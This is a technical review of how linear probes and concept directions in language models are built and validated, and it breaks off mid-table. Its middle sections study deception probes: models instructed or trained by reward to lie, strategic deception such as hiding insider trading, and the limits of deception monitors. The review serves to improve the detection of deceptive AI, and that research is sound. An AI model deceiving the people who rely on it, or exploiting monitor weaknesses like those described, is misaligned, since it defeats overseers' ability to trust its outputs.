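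The baseline may also affect the paper's most striking result. In 420 test conversations, the pain score averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when the user mistreated the model, and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering. Users in physical pain produced the lowest scores of all 21 kinds of conversation, lower even than casual chat. The fear and negative-emotion directions responded more to the user's suffering than to mistreatment of the model. The pain direction subtracts fear and negative emotion, so a text that evokes them can get a lower pain score. Using one baseline for all the directions would show how much of the gap this subtraction explains.

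One control experiment suggests that subtracting fear doesn't explain all of the changes in the pain score. The researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This cut the pain score's rise above neutral conversations by about half. The fear score also fell slightly, so the drop in the pain score cannot have come from subtracting more fear.

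### Honest and deceptive instructions

For deception, the contrast is usually a pair of instructions, such as the honest and deceptive ones quoted earlier. The standard baseline is from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They inserted a true fact as the model's response and trained a logistic regression on the activations over that fact to predict which of the two instructions preceded it. The probe transferred well to scenarios involving strategic deception, such as hiding insider trading, with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

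Natarajan and colleagues tested this baseline on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B, and its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the task was to convince a user of something false, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. It also flagged harmless fiction. Probes trained on examples from a dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive responses, though these probes may have relied partly on vocabulary cues. The baseline failed because its contrast captured a different distinction.

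To find out which choices matter most, they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. An analysis of variance then gave the share of the variation in AUROC that each setting explained:

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each setting varied. For Gemma, the researchers tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model. Including very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share. The small effect of the training facts is partly a result of the design, because a fact that appears after both instructions doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

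As a remedy, Natarajan and colleagues propose targeted probes, each trained for one type of deception. They took 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy by Druckman and Bjork and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an instruction pair for each. The concealment pair, for example, consists of an instruction to be open about the basis of one's claims and an instruction to hide how one knows things or leave out relevant context.

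Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the baseline. Using the best single probe for all datasets gained 0.032. But the researchers chose the targeted probes after seeing their results on the same data, so 0.108 is the most that choosing among these probes could have gained on these datasets.

The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697 on the MASK questions, also looks bigger than it is. Reversing the baseline's scores would have given 0.626, although a developer would have had to know in advance to reverse them.

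Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. The researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tried it on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. They also generated a dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Many of the probes did well on several datasets, so the types share much of their signal. The generated data also favour the method, because the researchers made them by instructing the model to deceive in a particular way, much as in training.

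### When two properties coincide in every example

If two properties agree on every training example, the data cannot determine which of them a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A new code on each trial specifies which letter stands for 0 and which for 1, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

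With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A researcher who trains a "truth" probe on ally trials would get exactly the same probe by training it to predict the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth is then a pair it ranks wrongly for the prescribed answer, so

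AUROC(answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A difference in means shows how such a probe can go wrong. Suppose that the bit itself changes the activation by a vector t and the prescribed answer changes it by r. On ally trials the two changes occur together, so the direction is t + r. On rival trials the answer is reversed, and changing the bit from 0 to 1 changes the activation by t − r. Apart from a scaling factor, the probe's average score then changes by

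(t + r) · (t − r) = ‖t‖² − ‖r‖²

If the answer affects the activation more than the bit does, this is negative, and the probe tends to rank rival trials backwards even though the model still represents the bit. If the training data has equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the direction is the average of t + r and t − r, which is t, so the effect of the answer cancels out.

Jayabahu used logistic regression and found this pattern in several models. The last two columns give the AUROC for the true bit on new rival trials, at the final layer:

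| Model | Rival trials with a false answer | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The second probe recovers the bit from the same activations, so training did not teach the model to hide or forget the truth, although the value of 0.006 alone might suggest that it did. In the first three models, the ally-only probe also worked perfectly in some earlier layers and reversed later, as expected if the answer's effect grows towards the output. In the last model, the answer to a rival did not depend on the bit, and the ally-only probe did not reverse. Aliasing makes a probe's meaning uncertain, but it does not determine which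 of the two properties the probe will follow.

The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, which limits the comparison. It also needed correctly labelled cases of deception, which a developer may not have. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe could be reading a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe recovered it only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in that version none of the tested models deceived rivals reliably.

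Instruction pairs have a related problem, because a model told to deceive does not always lie. Jayabahu derived how often the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied". If the two instructions are equally common and each answer is either true or false, the agreement is

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the share of lies under each instruction, counting only trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. A Llama model that lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and in 68.8% under the deceptive one gives a γ of 0.785. A Gemma model that always obeyed gives 1, so its answers contained no case that could distinguish the two labels. Even at 0.95, a researcher needs about 500 trials to find 25 on which the labels disagree.

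The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and of Natarajan and colleagues are trained on inserted statements, so the model does not lie in the training data. Natarajan and colleagues believe that their probes capture the intention to deceive, but their training examples cannot separate this intention from the presence of an instruction in the prompt. When Jayabahu inserted responses that made no claim about the secret bit, a probe could still distinguish the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception.

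### Obedience, likelihood and role-play

Truth also tends to coincide with other properties in ordinary training data. Models usually follow instructions when they answer honestly, and they usually find true statements more likely than false ones. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that reverse such connections:

- **Obedience.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.
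- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **The beliefs of a role.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.

Each of eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed when the model played a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the same role-play instruction preceded both true and false answers, so that the instruction no longer indicated the label.

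Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best in the role-play data. Since its training data deal directly with obedience, its success on the other two tests is more informative.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four. They did poorly when the model told users what they wanted to hear, and when it had been instructed to be dishonest, so that telling the truth meant disobeying. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Broader training data can therefore separate properties that usually coincide, if the researcher has thought of them.

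### Which words the model answers with

Researchers who use a question-and-answer format also have to choose the answer words. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. They asked two models whether statements were true, and trained linear probes to predict the model's answer from its activation on the statement alone. The first figure in each cell is the F1 score for agreement with the model's preferred answer, where 1 is perfect. The second is how far the predicted probabilities differ from the model's own (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 0 if they are identical). All the figures are for a middle layer:

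| Answer words | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| True/False | 0.94, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.42 |
| Valid/Invalid | 0.93, 0.04 | 0.91, 0.39 |
| Yes/No | 0.93, 0.04 | 0.92, 0.27 |

The choice of pair made hardly any difference for Llama, at this layer or elsewhere. For Gemma, the preferred answers were about equally easy to predict at this layer, but the probabilities were not, and F1 scores varied more in earlier layers. These results suggest that a probe can be found with any of the three pairs. They do not show that the three probes use the same direction, because Valer and colleagues trained a new probe for each pair.

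Using a fixed pair of answer words also causes aliasing. If the model answers "True" whenever a statement is true, a probe at the answer position could be measuring either the truth of the statement or the word the model is about to produce. Jayabahu's game avoids this by changing the letter code. At the final layer of a Mistral model, separate probes recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 and the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975. Since both are present at that layer, a probe trained with fixed answer words could easily mix them.

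### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The deception that worries developers usually happens without an instruction to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without such instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed data, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous data, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it did.

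At the layer where probes worked best, the directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Both are far above the 0.011 expected by chance, but the directions are still about 59 and 64 degrees apart. These similarities are for activations on the response, and at the last token of the prompt they were only 0.052 and 0.008.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of the instructed cases correctly, averaged over honest and deceptive responses. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous cases, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples then correctly classified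 99.5% of the honest spontaneous responses, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it also detects the more obvious instructed kind. The labels may also contribute, because instructed examples were labelled by their prompt and spontaneous ones by what the model said, so a probe trained on instructed examples could learn to detect the instruction. The study used one model and scenarios written by GPT-5 mini, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

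The instructed directions were often better for steering. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised a judge's fabrication score on spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. For omission on the same scenarios, the spontaneous direction did better, scoring 88 compared with 76 for the instructed direction. The best contrast for detecting deception is therefore not always the best for causing or suppressing it.

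### Is a different contrast an error?

The right contrast set arguably depends on what the direction is for, so a change in the result is not in itself a mistake. On this view, the cosines of 0.12 and 0.58 are both correct but measure different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a model distinguishes pain from fear needs fear among the controls. A researcher who wants a detector for any kind of distress should use a neutral baseline, because including fear among the controls removes much of what the detector should pick up.

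Von Klinski and colleagues' definition of lying is a choice of this kind. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They concede that such statements are not clear cases of deception, but argue that users see the same false content either way. If the aim were to find statements that contradict the character's beliefs, a probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther's statements would be a success rather than a failure.

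This reply is convincing when researchers choose the contrast for a stated purpose and describe the direction accordingly. It does not justify differences between contrasts meant to measure the same thing. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new truth probe on the ally trials for each. All the probes were supposed to detect the same bit, yet their AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With two of the wordings, the model deceived rivals equally often, about 80% of the time, but the probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

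When Jayabahu instead used a single probe trained with one reference wording, the range narrowed to 0.875–1.000. This probe scored 0.986 on the wording that had produced 0.080. Both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, so an ordinary check on held-out data would not have shown which one to trust.

We cannot tell from the 70.6% found by Natarajan and colleagues how much of the variation is error. They wrote some instruction pairs for different types of deception, which should give different results, and 34 pairs that only reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. A single figure for the effect of the instruction pair combines both kinds of variation. A better measure would compare how much AUROC varies among rewordings of one contrast with how much it varies between contrasts that serve different purposes.

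Choosing by purpose is also harder for a monitor that has to catch deception of an unknown type. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers define the threat they care about most and consider combining several targeted probes. But each added probe can bring its own false alarms. If 16 probes each independently flagged 1% of honest responses, together they would flag about 15%. The real figure would probably be lower because many of the probes give similar scores, but that would also reduce the benefit of combining them.

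## How many words or texts are enough

A longer list of seed words or texts reduces sampling error, which arises because any list contains some unusual items by chance. It does not reduce selection error, which arises when every item comes from the same skewed source, such as a text generator that often makes nervous characters wipe their hands on their jeans.

Suppose that each matched pair of texts gives the activation difference

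dᵢ = s + b + eᵢ

Here s is the shift that the concept causes, b is the average shift that the source adds, and eᵢ is the part specific to pair i. The eᵢ average out over a long list, so the difference in means approaches s + b. If b is perpendicular to s and half as long, the resulting direction is 27 degrees from s. Two researchers who use long lists from the same source will then get nearly the same direction, with the same error.

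### The expected agreement between two lists

Researchers can measure sampling error by building the direction twice, from separate lists, and taking the cosine similarity of the results. Let m = s + b be the part that both lists share, and let σ² be the noise variance, meaning the average squared length of eᵢ. With n pairs in each list, the two directions are m + ē and m + ē′, where ē and ē′ are the average errors. These errors are unrelated, so the dot product of the two directions is ‖m‖² on average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, so the squared length of each direction is ‖m‖² + σ²/n on average. Dividing one by the other gives

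cos ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + σ²/n) = 1 / (1 + r/n), where r = σ² / ‖m‖²

The approximation holds if the items are independent draws from the same source, both lists have the same number of items, and the noise is spread over many dimensions, so that the dot product and the vector lengths stay close to their averages. If researchers draw the two sides separately instead of in matched pairs, σ² is the sum of the two sides' variances.

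The expected agreement depends heavily on r:

| Items in each list | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Reaching an agreement of 0.9 takes about 9r items. A single direction is closer to m than to another direction of the same kind, because m contains no errors. Its cosine similarity with m is 1/√(1 + r/n), the square root of the agreement.

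### A test with two million stories

Scherbakov and colleagues produced the largest dataset for testing this formula. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash together wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 concept pairs, or 2,072,000 in total, at a cost of about $500. The researchers built directions in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They averaged the activations over each story, excluding its first 50 tokens.

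They then examined in three of these models how the results change with the number of stories. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest model, and each model's figure is the median over all 1,036 pairs:

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Agreement of two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Directions built from 8 stories per side already classify well, but two of them are typically 62 to 67 degrees apart. Solving the formula for r gives r = 8 (1/cos − 1), or between 9 and 12.5. With these values, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches what the researchers measured. The errors of individual stories therefore average out much as independent errors would, at least over this range.

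The formula is less accurate for the full set. When Scherbakov and colleagues split the 1,000 stories per side into two halves, the directions agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, while the same values of r predict about 0.98. To match the observed agreement, r would have to fall to between 2.5 and 3. Quarters of 250 stories agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, which gives the same low r. The formula therefore fits both the small and the large samples, but only with a different amount of noise in each.

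A likely reason for the drop in r is how the researchers drew the stories. They kept each story together with its partner from the same setup in the halves and quarters, but drew the two sides independently in the smaller samples. Partners share characters, plot, genre and language, so the effects of these cancel in the difference between the two sides. If the two sides vary equally and partners have a correlation of κ, pairing multiplies the noise variance by 1 − κ. A κ of about 0.75, which is plausible for two versions of one story, would explain the drop. If the halves also contained similar numbers of stories in each language and genre, their agreement would rise further. Both explanations are conjecture until someone compares matched and unmatched samples of the same size. If pairing does explain the drop, about 25 matched pairs would give the same agreement of 0.9 as about 100 unmatched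 stories per side.

Concepts also differ greatly in how quickly their directions settle. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization (pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal) were among the slowest 5% in every model, so several of the concepts that matter most for monitoring AI systems may need longer lists than the median pair. Pairs settled more slowly when their two sides used similar words, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The formula can explain this, because two sides that differ little have a short m and therefore a large r. A small pilot can help identify slow pairs in advance, since the AUROC of directions built from 8 stories per side had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how well the pair's directions agreed in larger samples.

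### Why classification succeeds before the direction settles

A classifier only has to put most texts on the correct side, and many directions can do that. If activations vary equally in every dimension, a direction v separates the averages of the two sides by cos(v, m) times as much as the best direction, m. Suppose m separates the averages by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. A direction from a short list with an agreement of 0.43 has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with m, so it separates them by 2.6 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. The errors turn the direction far from m, but mostly into dimensions that hardly affect the ranking of the test texts.

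Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found a similar gap for pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They built difference-in-means directions in three Gemma 4 models and in AfroLlama, and compared directions from separate sets of 28 and 32 pairs. The last two columns apply the formula to their results with n = 30:

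| Language | Agreement across the four models | Implied r | Pairs needed for an agreement of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 4–11 | 40–100 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 9–21 | 85–190 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 45–270 | 400–2,400 |

Classifiers trained at the same layers beat chance in all three languages. In the model with an agreement of 0.10 for Yoruba, the classifier was right only 62.5% of the time, so the Yoruba results are weaker evidence than the story data that a direction can classify well and still be unstable. Said and colleagues also found that the difference in means agreed better between samples than classifier weights did, in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that they could compare.

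The estimates in the last column are probably too low for anyone who adds pairs on the same topics. The 60 pairs covered only 15 topics, four pairs for each, and pairs on one topic share some of their errors. With T topics and k pairs per topic, the noise variance of the average is

A/T + B/(Tk)

where A is the variance between topics and B the variance within them. A larger k reduces only the second term. Twenty new pairs on five new topics are therefore worth more than twenty new pairs on topics already in the list.

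### When the two lists overlap

The formula applies to lists with no items in common. Directions from overlapping lists share some of their errors, so they are more similar than directions from independent lists. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how quickly steering vectors stabilise as pairs are added, using 36 multiple-choice behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were drawn from those 500, so the expected cosine is √[(1 + r/500) / (1 + r/150)]. A value of 0.95 implies an r of about 24, at which vectors from two independent lists of 150 pairs would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.86.

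The effect is stronger for a bootstrap, which draws a new list of the same length from the original one and allows repeats. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care and fairness, with 32 pairs for each. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so each probe has far more parameters than training texts, and the paper warns that its accuracy can then be robust even though its direction is noisy. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 bootstrap lists and counted its direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

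That standard is lenient. For a difference in means, the expected bootstrap cosine is √[(1 + r/n) / (1 + 2r/n)], which is still about 0.71 when the pairs have nothing in common. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an agreement of only 0.44 between independent lists. The figures would differ somewhat for the trained probes in this study, but the overlap between samples raises their cosines too.

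### Adding texts on one side only

Examples of a concept are often scarce, while random texts for the contrast set are nearly free. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when researchers add only random examples. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept from random inputs, and researchers first used it to explain image classifiers. For a difference in means with a fixed set of concept examples and N random ones, its variance is exactly

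tr(Σ_z) / N

where tr(Σ_z) is the variance of the random examples' activations, summed over all dimensions. Twice as many random examples therefore halve the variance. The paper proves that the variance of logistic regression weights also falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large, under some technical conditions.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and image-text combinations, using 10 to 300 random examples. For text, the concepts were hand-picked lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. In an early layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the variance of the difference in means followed 1/N almost perfectly, where N is the number of random examples. The 1/N rule fit logistic regression less well over this range. Its best-fitting curve was 4.02/N + 0.12, so at 300 random examples the constant made up about 90% of the fitted variance.

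These variances leave out the error from the concept examples, because the researchers held those examples fixed. If another group chooses its own M concept words, the variance becomes

tr(Σ_x) / M + tr(Σ_z) / N

and no number of random texts reduces the first term. Suppose that both sides vary equally and that lists of ten words and ten random texts agree at 0.50. With unlimited random texts, the agreement rises only to 0.67. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that more concept examples also stabilize the direction, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

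They also found that some results stay unstable even when the direction stabilizes. One common score is the share of inputs for which moving along the direction would raise the model's score for a class, and its variance often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs near the border between raising and lowering the class score, where a tiny change in the direction reverses the effect, much as small changes moved professions from male to female in the gender studies. Averaging the score over several independently drawn contrast sets worked better than enlarging one set.

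### Lists of five to twenty words

No single number of seed words is enough for every concept, because r varies so widely. The gender pairs in static embeddings are probably a favourable case. If the difference vectors of two single pairs have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, r is 1, and the directions from two lists of ten such pairs should have a similarity of about 0.91, even though Zhang and colleagues found that single pairs disagree on many professions. New pairs may agree less well than the ten in that study, which include closely related pairs such as she–he and her–his.

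With the r of about 10 from the unmatched stories, two lists of five items agree at 0.33 and two lists of twenty at 0.67. Nobody has shown that this r applies to single words in short prompts, which vary less than 300-word stories but provide far fewer tokens to average over. A researcher with 20 words can estimate r by building a direction from each half of the list and comparing the two, although an estimate from ten words per half is imprecise. Until r is estimated, a high AUROC from a list of this length is evidence that the model's activations distinguish the two sides, but not that another list would give the same direction or that the angle between two such directions is very informative.

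A short list also makes the direction look stronger than it is. The squared length of the difference in means is about ‖m‖² (1 + r/n). If r is 10, a vector from 8 items is about 1.5 times as long as m, while one from 128 items is only about 1.04 times as long. This is consistent with *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where the raw activation differences shrank and steering improved as the researchers added examples.

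Adding seed words does not always help, because the number of good ones is limited. After "she", "woman" and "daughter", a researcher soon reaches words like "sororal" and "countrywoman", which appeared in one of the least coherent gender lists that Antoniak and Mimno examined. Such words are rarer and less typical, so selection error can grow even as sampling error falls. With generated stories, researchers can produce practically as many as they want, but the variety of the sources is limited.

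### Testing for selection error

Comparing two lists from the same source can't reveal selection error, because both lists share it. Said and colleagues found an extreme case in AfroLlama. In an early layer, the direction for Yoruba sentiment was highly reproducible, with an agreement of 0.94 between samples, but it was almost entirely about sentence length, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.997 to a length direction. They therefore excluded layers where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more.

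A more general test is to change the source. Scherbakov and colleagues built each direction without the stories from one language, genre or generator, and used it to classify the stories they had left out. They also compared it with a direction built only from those stories. The last column gives the cosine that sampling error alone would produce, using the low r of the matched stories and allowing for the unequal numbers of stories:

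| Group left out | AUROC | Cosine of the two directions | Expected from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The cosines show that the source affects the direction, although it makes little difference to the classification results. The effect is clearest for the generators, because each set has 500 stories per side, as in the random halves. Directions from the two generators are about 30 degrees apart, compared with about 6 degrees for random halves. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the agreement between random halves as a baseline for the cosine between two directions, since finite samples rarely reach a cosine of 1 even when the true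 direction is the same.

If the habits of the two generators are unrelated and equally strong, the formula for sampling error also works with generators in place of stories. A cosine of 0.87 then means that a direction from one generator lies about 21 degrees from the part the two share, however many stories that generator writes. Averaging the two directions reduces the angle to about 15 degrees, and more independent generators would reduce it further. A researcher with a fixed budget and several hundred stories from one model would therefore gain more from a second model than from another thousand stories by the first.

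The real selection error could be larger than these angles suggest, because the generators were not fully independent. Both were given the same one-sentence descriptions, the same instructions and, in every request, the same two sample stories. A skew from the descriptions, or one common to language models when they write fiction, would affect both generators in the same way and so would not lower the cosine of 0.87. The two sides of each pair also kept their different vocabularies in all of these tests, so Scherbakov and colleagues ran a separate test that masked the most distinctive words.

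## Whether a probe reads the concept or its vocabulary

Two matched stories can share characters, plot and genre and still use different words. Scherbakov and colleagues generated English stories about either admitting or hiding an error, and "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting it and none of the 200 about hiding it. To test how well vocabulary alone separates the stories in each concept pair, they classified them from counts of words and word pairs, without a language model. The median AUROC across concept pairs was 0.986, and 0.984 after they removed the 107 most common function words, such as "the" and "to". A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on these stories could therefore be detecting the concept, the words that go with it, or both.

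This ambiguity does little harm when the words and the concept usually occur together. Most people who write "sorry" are admitting something, so a detector of apologies will find most admissions. Detecting deception is harder, because the monitored system may choose honest-sounding words. Word counts did worse at separating truthfulness from lying, with an AUROC of 0.834, but a probe could still learn plenty from vocabulary.

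The simplest vocabulary reader gives each word w a fixed score g(w) and averages the scores over the n words of a text:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ g(wᵢ)

Averaging static word vectors and projecting the average onto a direction is a reader of this kind. Replacing the word w with w′ changes its score by

[g(w′) − g(w)] / n

whatever the other words are. Changing "1000" to "8000" thus has the same effect in a sentence about milligrams of a painkiller as in an equally long sentence about steps walked. If a probe responds to the first change and not to the second, adding up separate word scores cannot explain it. High accuracy on new stories, by contrast, is compatible with both explanations.

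### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues is a good test case because they tried to keep the seed words out of the texts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories about each of 171 emotions for each of 100 topics, and told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each one. Finally, they found the main axes along which activations on neutral dialogues vary, enough to account for 50% of the variance, and removed them from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

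The ban on naming the emotion seems to have worked when Claude wrote the stories. None of the 300 regenerated stories that Hollowell read broke it. But the ban removes only the seed word and its synonyms. Words associated mainly with one emotion, such as "funeral" with grief, can still affect the vector, as can the nervous characters' habit of wiping their hands.

Sofroniew and colleagues write that some confounds from the stories probably remain. They found that the vectors respond most strongly to the parts of a story that express or imply the emotion, and take this as a sign that the vectors mainly represent the emotion. But vectors that represented only vocabulary would respond in much the same way, since those parts also contain the emotional words.

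### Same words, different meaning

Better evidence comes from prompts whose meaning changes while their wording stays nearly the same. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responded more strongly to the higher dose, especially at the last token before the model's reply. The user's cheerful words are the same in both versions, so they cannot account for the change.

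Scherbakov and colleagues repeated this test in three smaller models and added ibuprofen, cough syrup and a control in which the user has walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps. The control uses the same numbers as their Tylenol prompt, and the sentences are almost equally long, so a probe that adds up word scores would respond nearly as much to the steps as to the dose. Scores along the directions they plotted rose with the drug doses but barely changed with the number of steps.

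They picked those directions, two for each model, from all 1,036 by a score that rewards a rise for the drugs and penalises a rise for the steps, so the flat line for the steps is partly a result of the selection. Naming the direction in advance, for example calm versus fear, would make the control much stronger. Still, the Tylenol result now holds in four models, and it is hard to explain unless the models somehow combine the number with the drug. They could have merely learned that high doses of Tylenol occur near words like "overdose", but that association would still link a whole phrase to its consequences, which is close to what a reader needs to know to be alarmed.

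Negation also suggests that the probe reads more than vocabulary. In early layers, the vector for a positive emotion responded similarly to a user who reported feeling the emotion and one who reported not feeling it. In late layers, the response to the negated report dropped to almost zero. A sum of word scores could produce this drop only if "not" had a large negative score for every emotion tested, but then any neutral sentence containing "not" would also score strongly negative.

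A third test gives weaker evidence. A user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In late layers, the "happy" vector's response differed between the versions throughout the description of the party. This shows that the vector's response at a word depends on earlier text. But a model that only carried the word "hard" forward would produce the same result, and so would an average over all the words of the prompt.

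### Preferences and steering

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked whether the vectors influence what the model chooses. They wrote 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between each pair, presented in both orders. They used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as chess ratings are computed from wins and losses. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion vectors' activation on the words describing the activity. The Elo scores correlated with activation of the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and with activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

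Next they added an emotion vector to the activations on half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity would win about 77% of previously even choices with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted the original preferences.

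This is good evidence that the model uses something in these vectors, but weaker evidence that it uses 35 separate emotions. The main axis of the emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the researchers picked the 35 to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference. If the choices depended only on pleasantness, "blissful" would still raise the scores, "hostile" would lower them and most other vectors would fall in between, producing a high correlation. The experiment also doesn't show how pleasantness got into the vectors, because a direction built from stories with pleasant vocabulary would contain it too.

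### What averaged word vectors can do

Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even just to the emotion words, might show a similar arrangement of emotions. Barenholtz tested whether static word embeddings can also recognise the emotion in a story. The test used 709 stories for 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a small Qwen model. This model followed the ban on naming emotions far less reliably than Claude. Of the 1,300 generated texts, which included some neutral dialogues, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion.

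Barenholtz represented each story by the plain average of its words' vectors, then followed the original recipe and held out a quarter of the topics for testing. A second set of directions used no stories. Each direction was the static vector for one emotion word minus the average vector for the other eleven.

| Static embedding | AUROC, built from stories | AUROC, built from the word | Correct of twelve, stories | Correct of twelve, word |
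|---|---|---|---|---|
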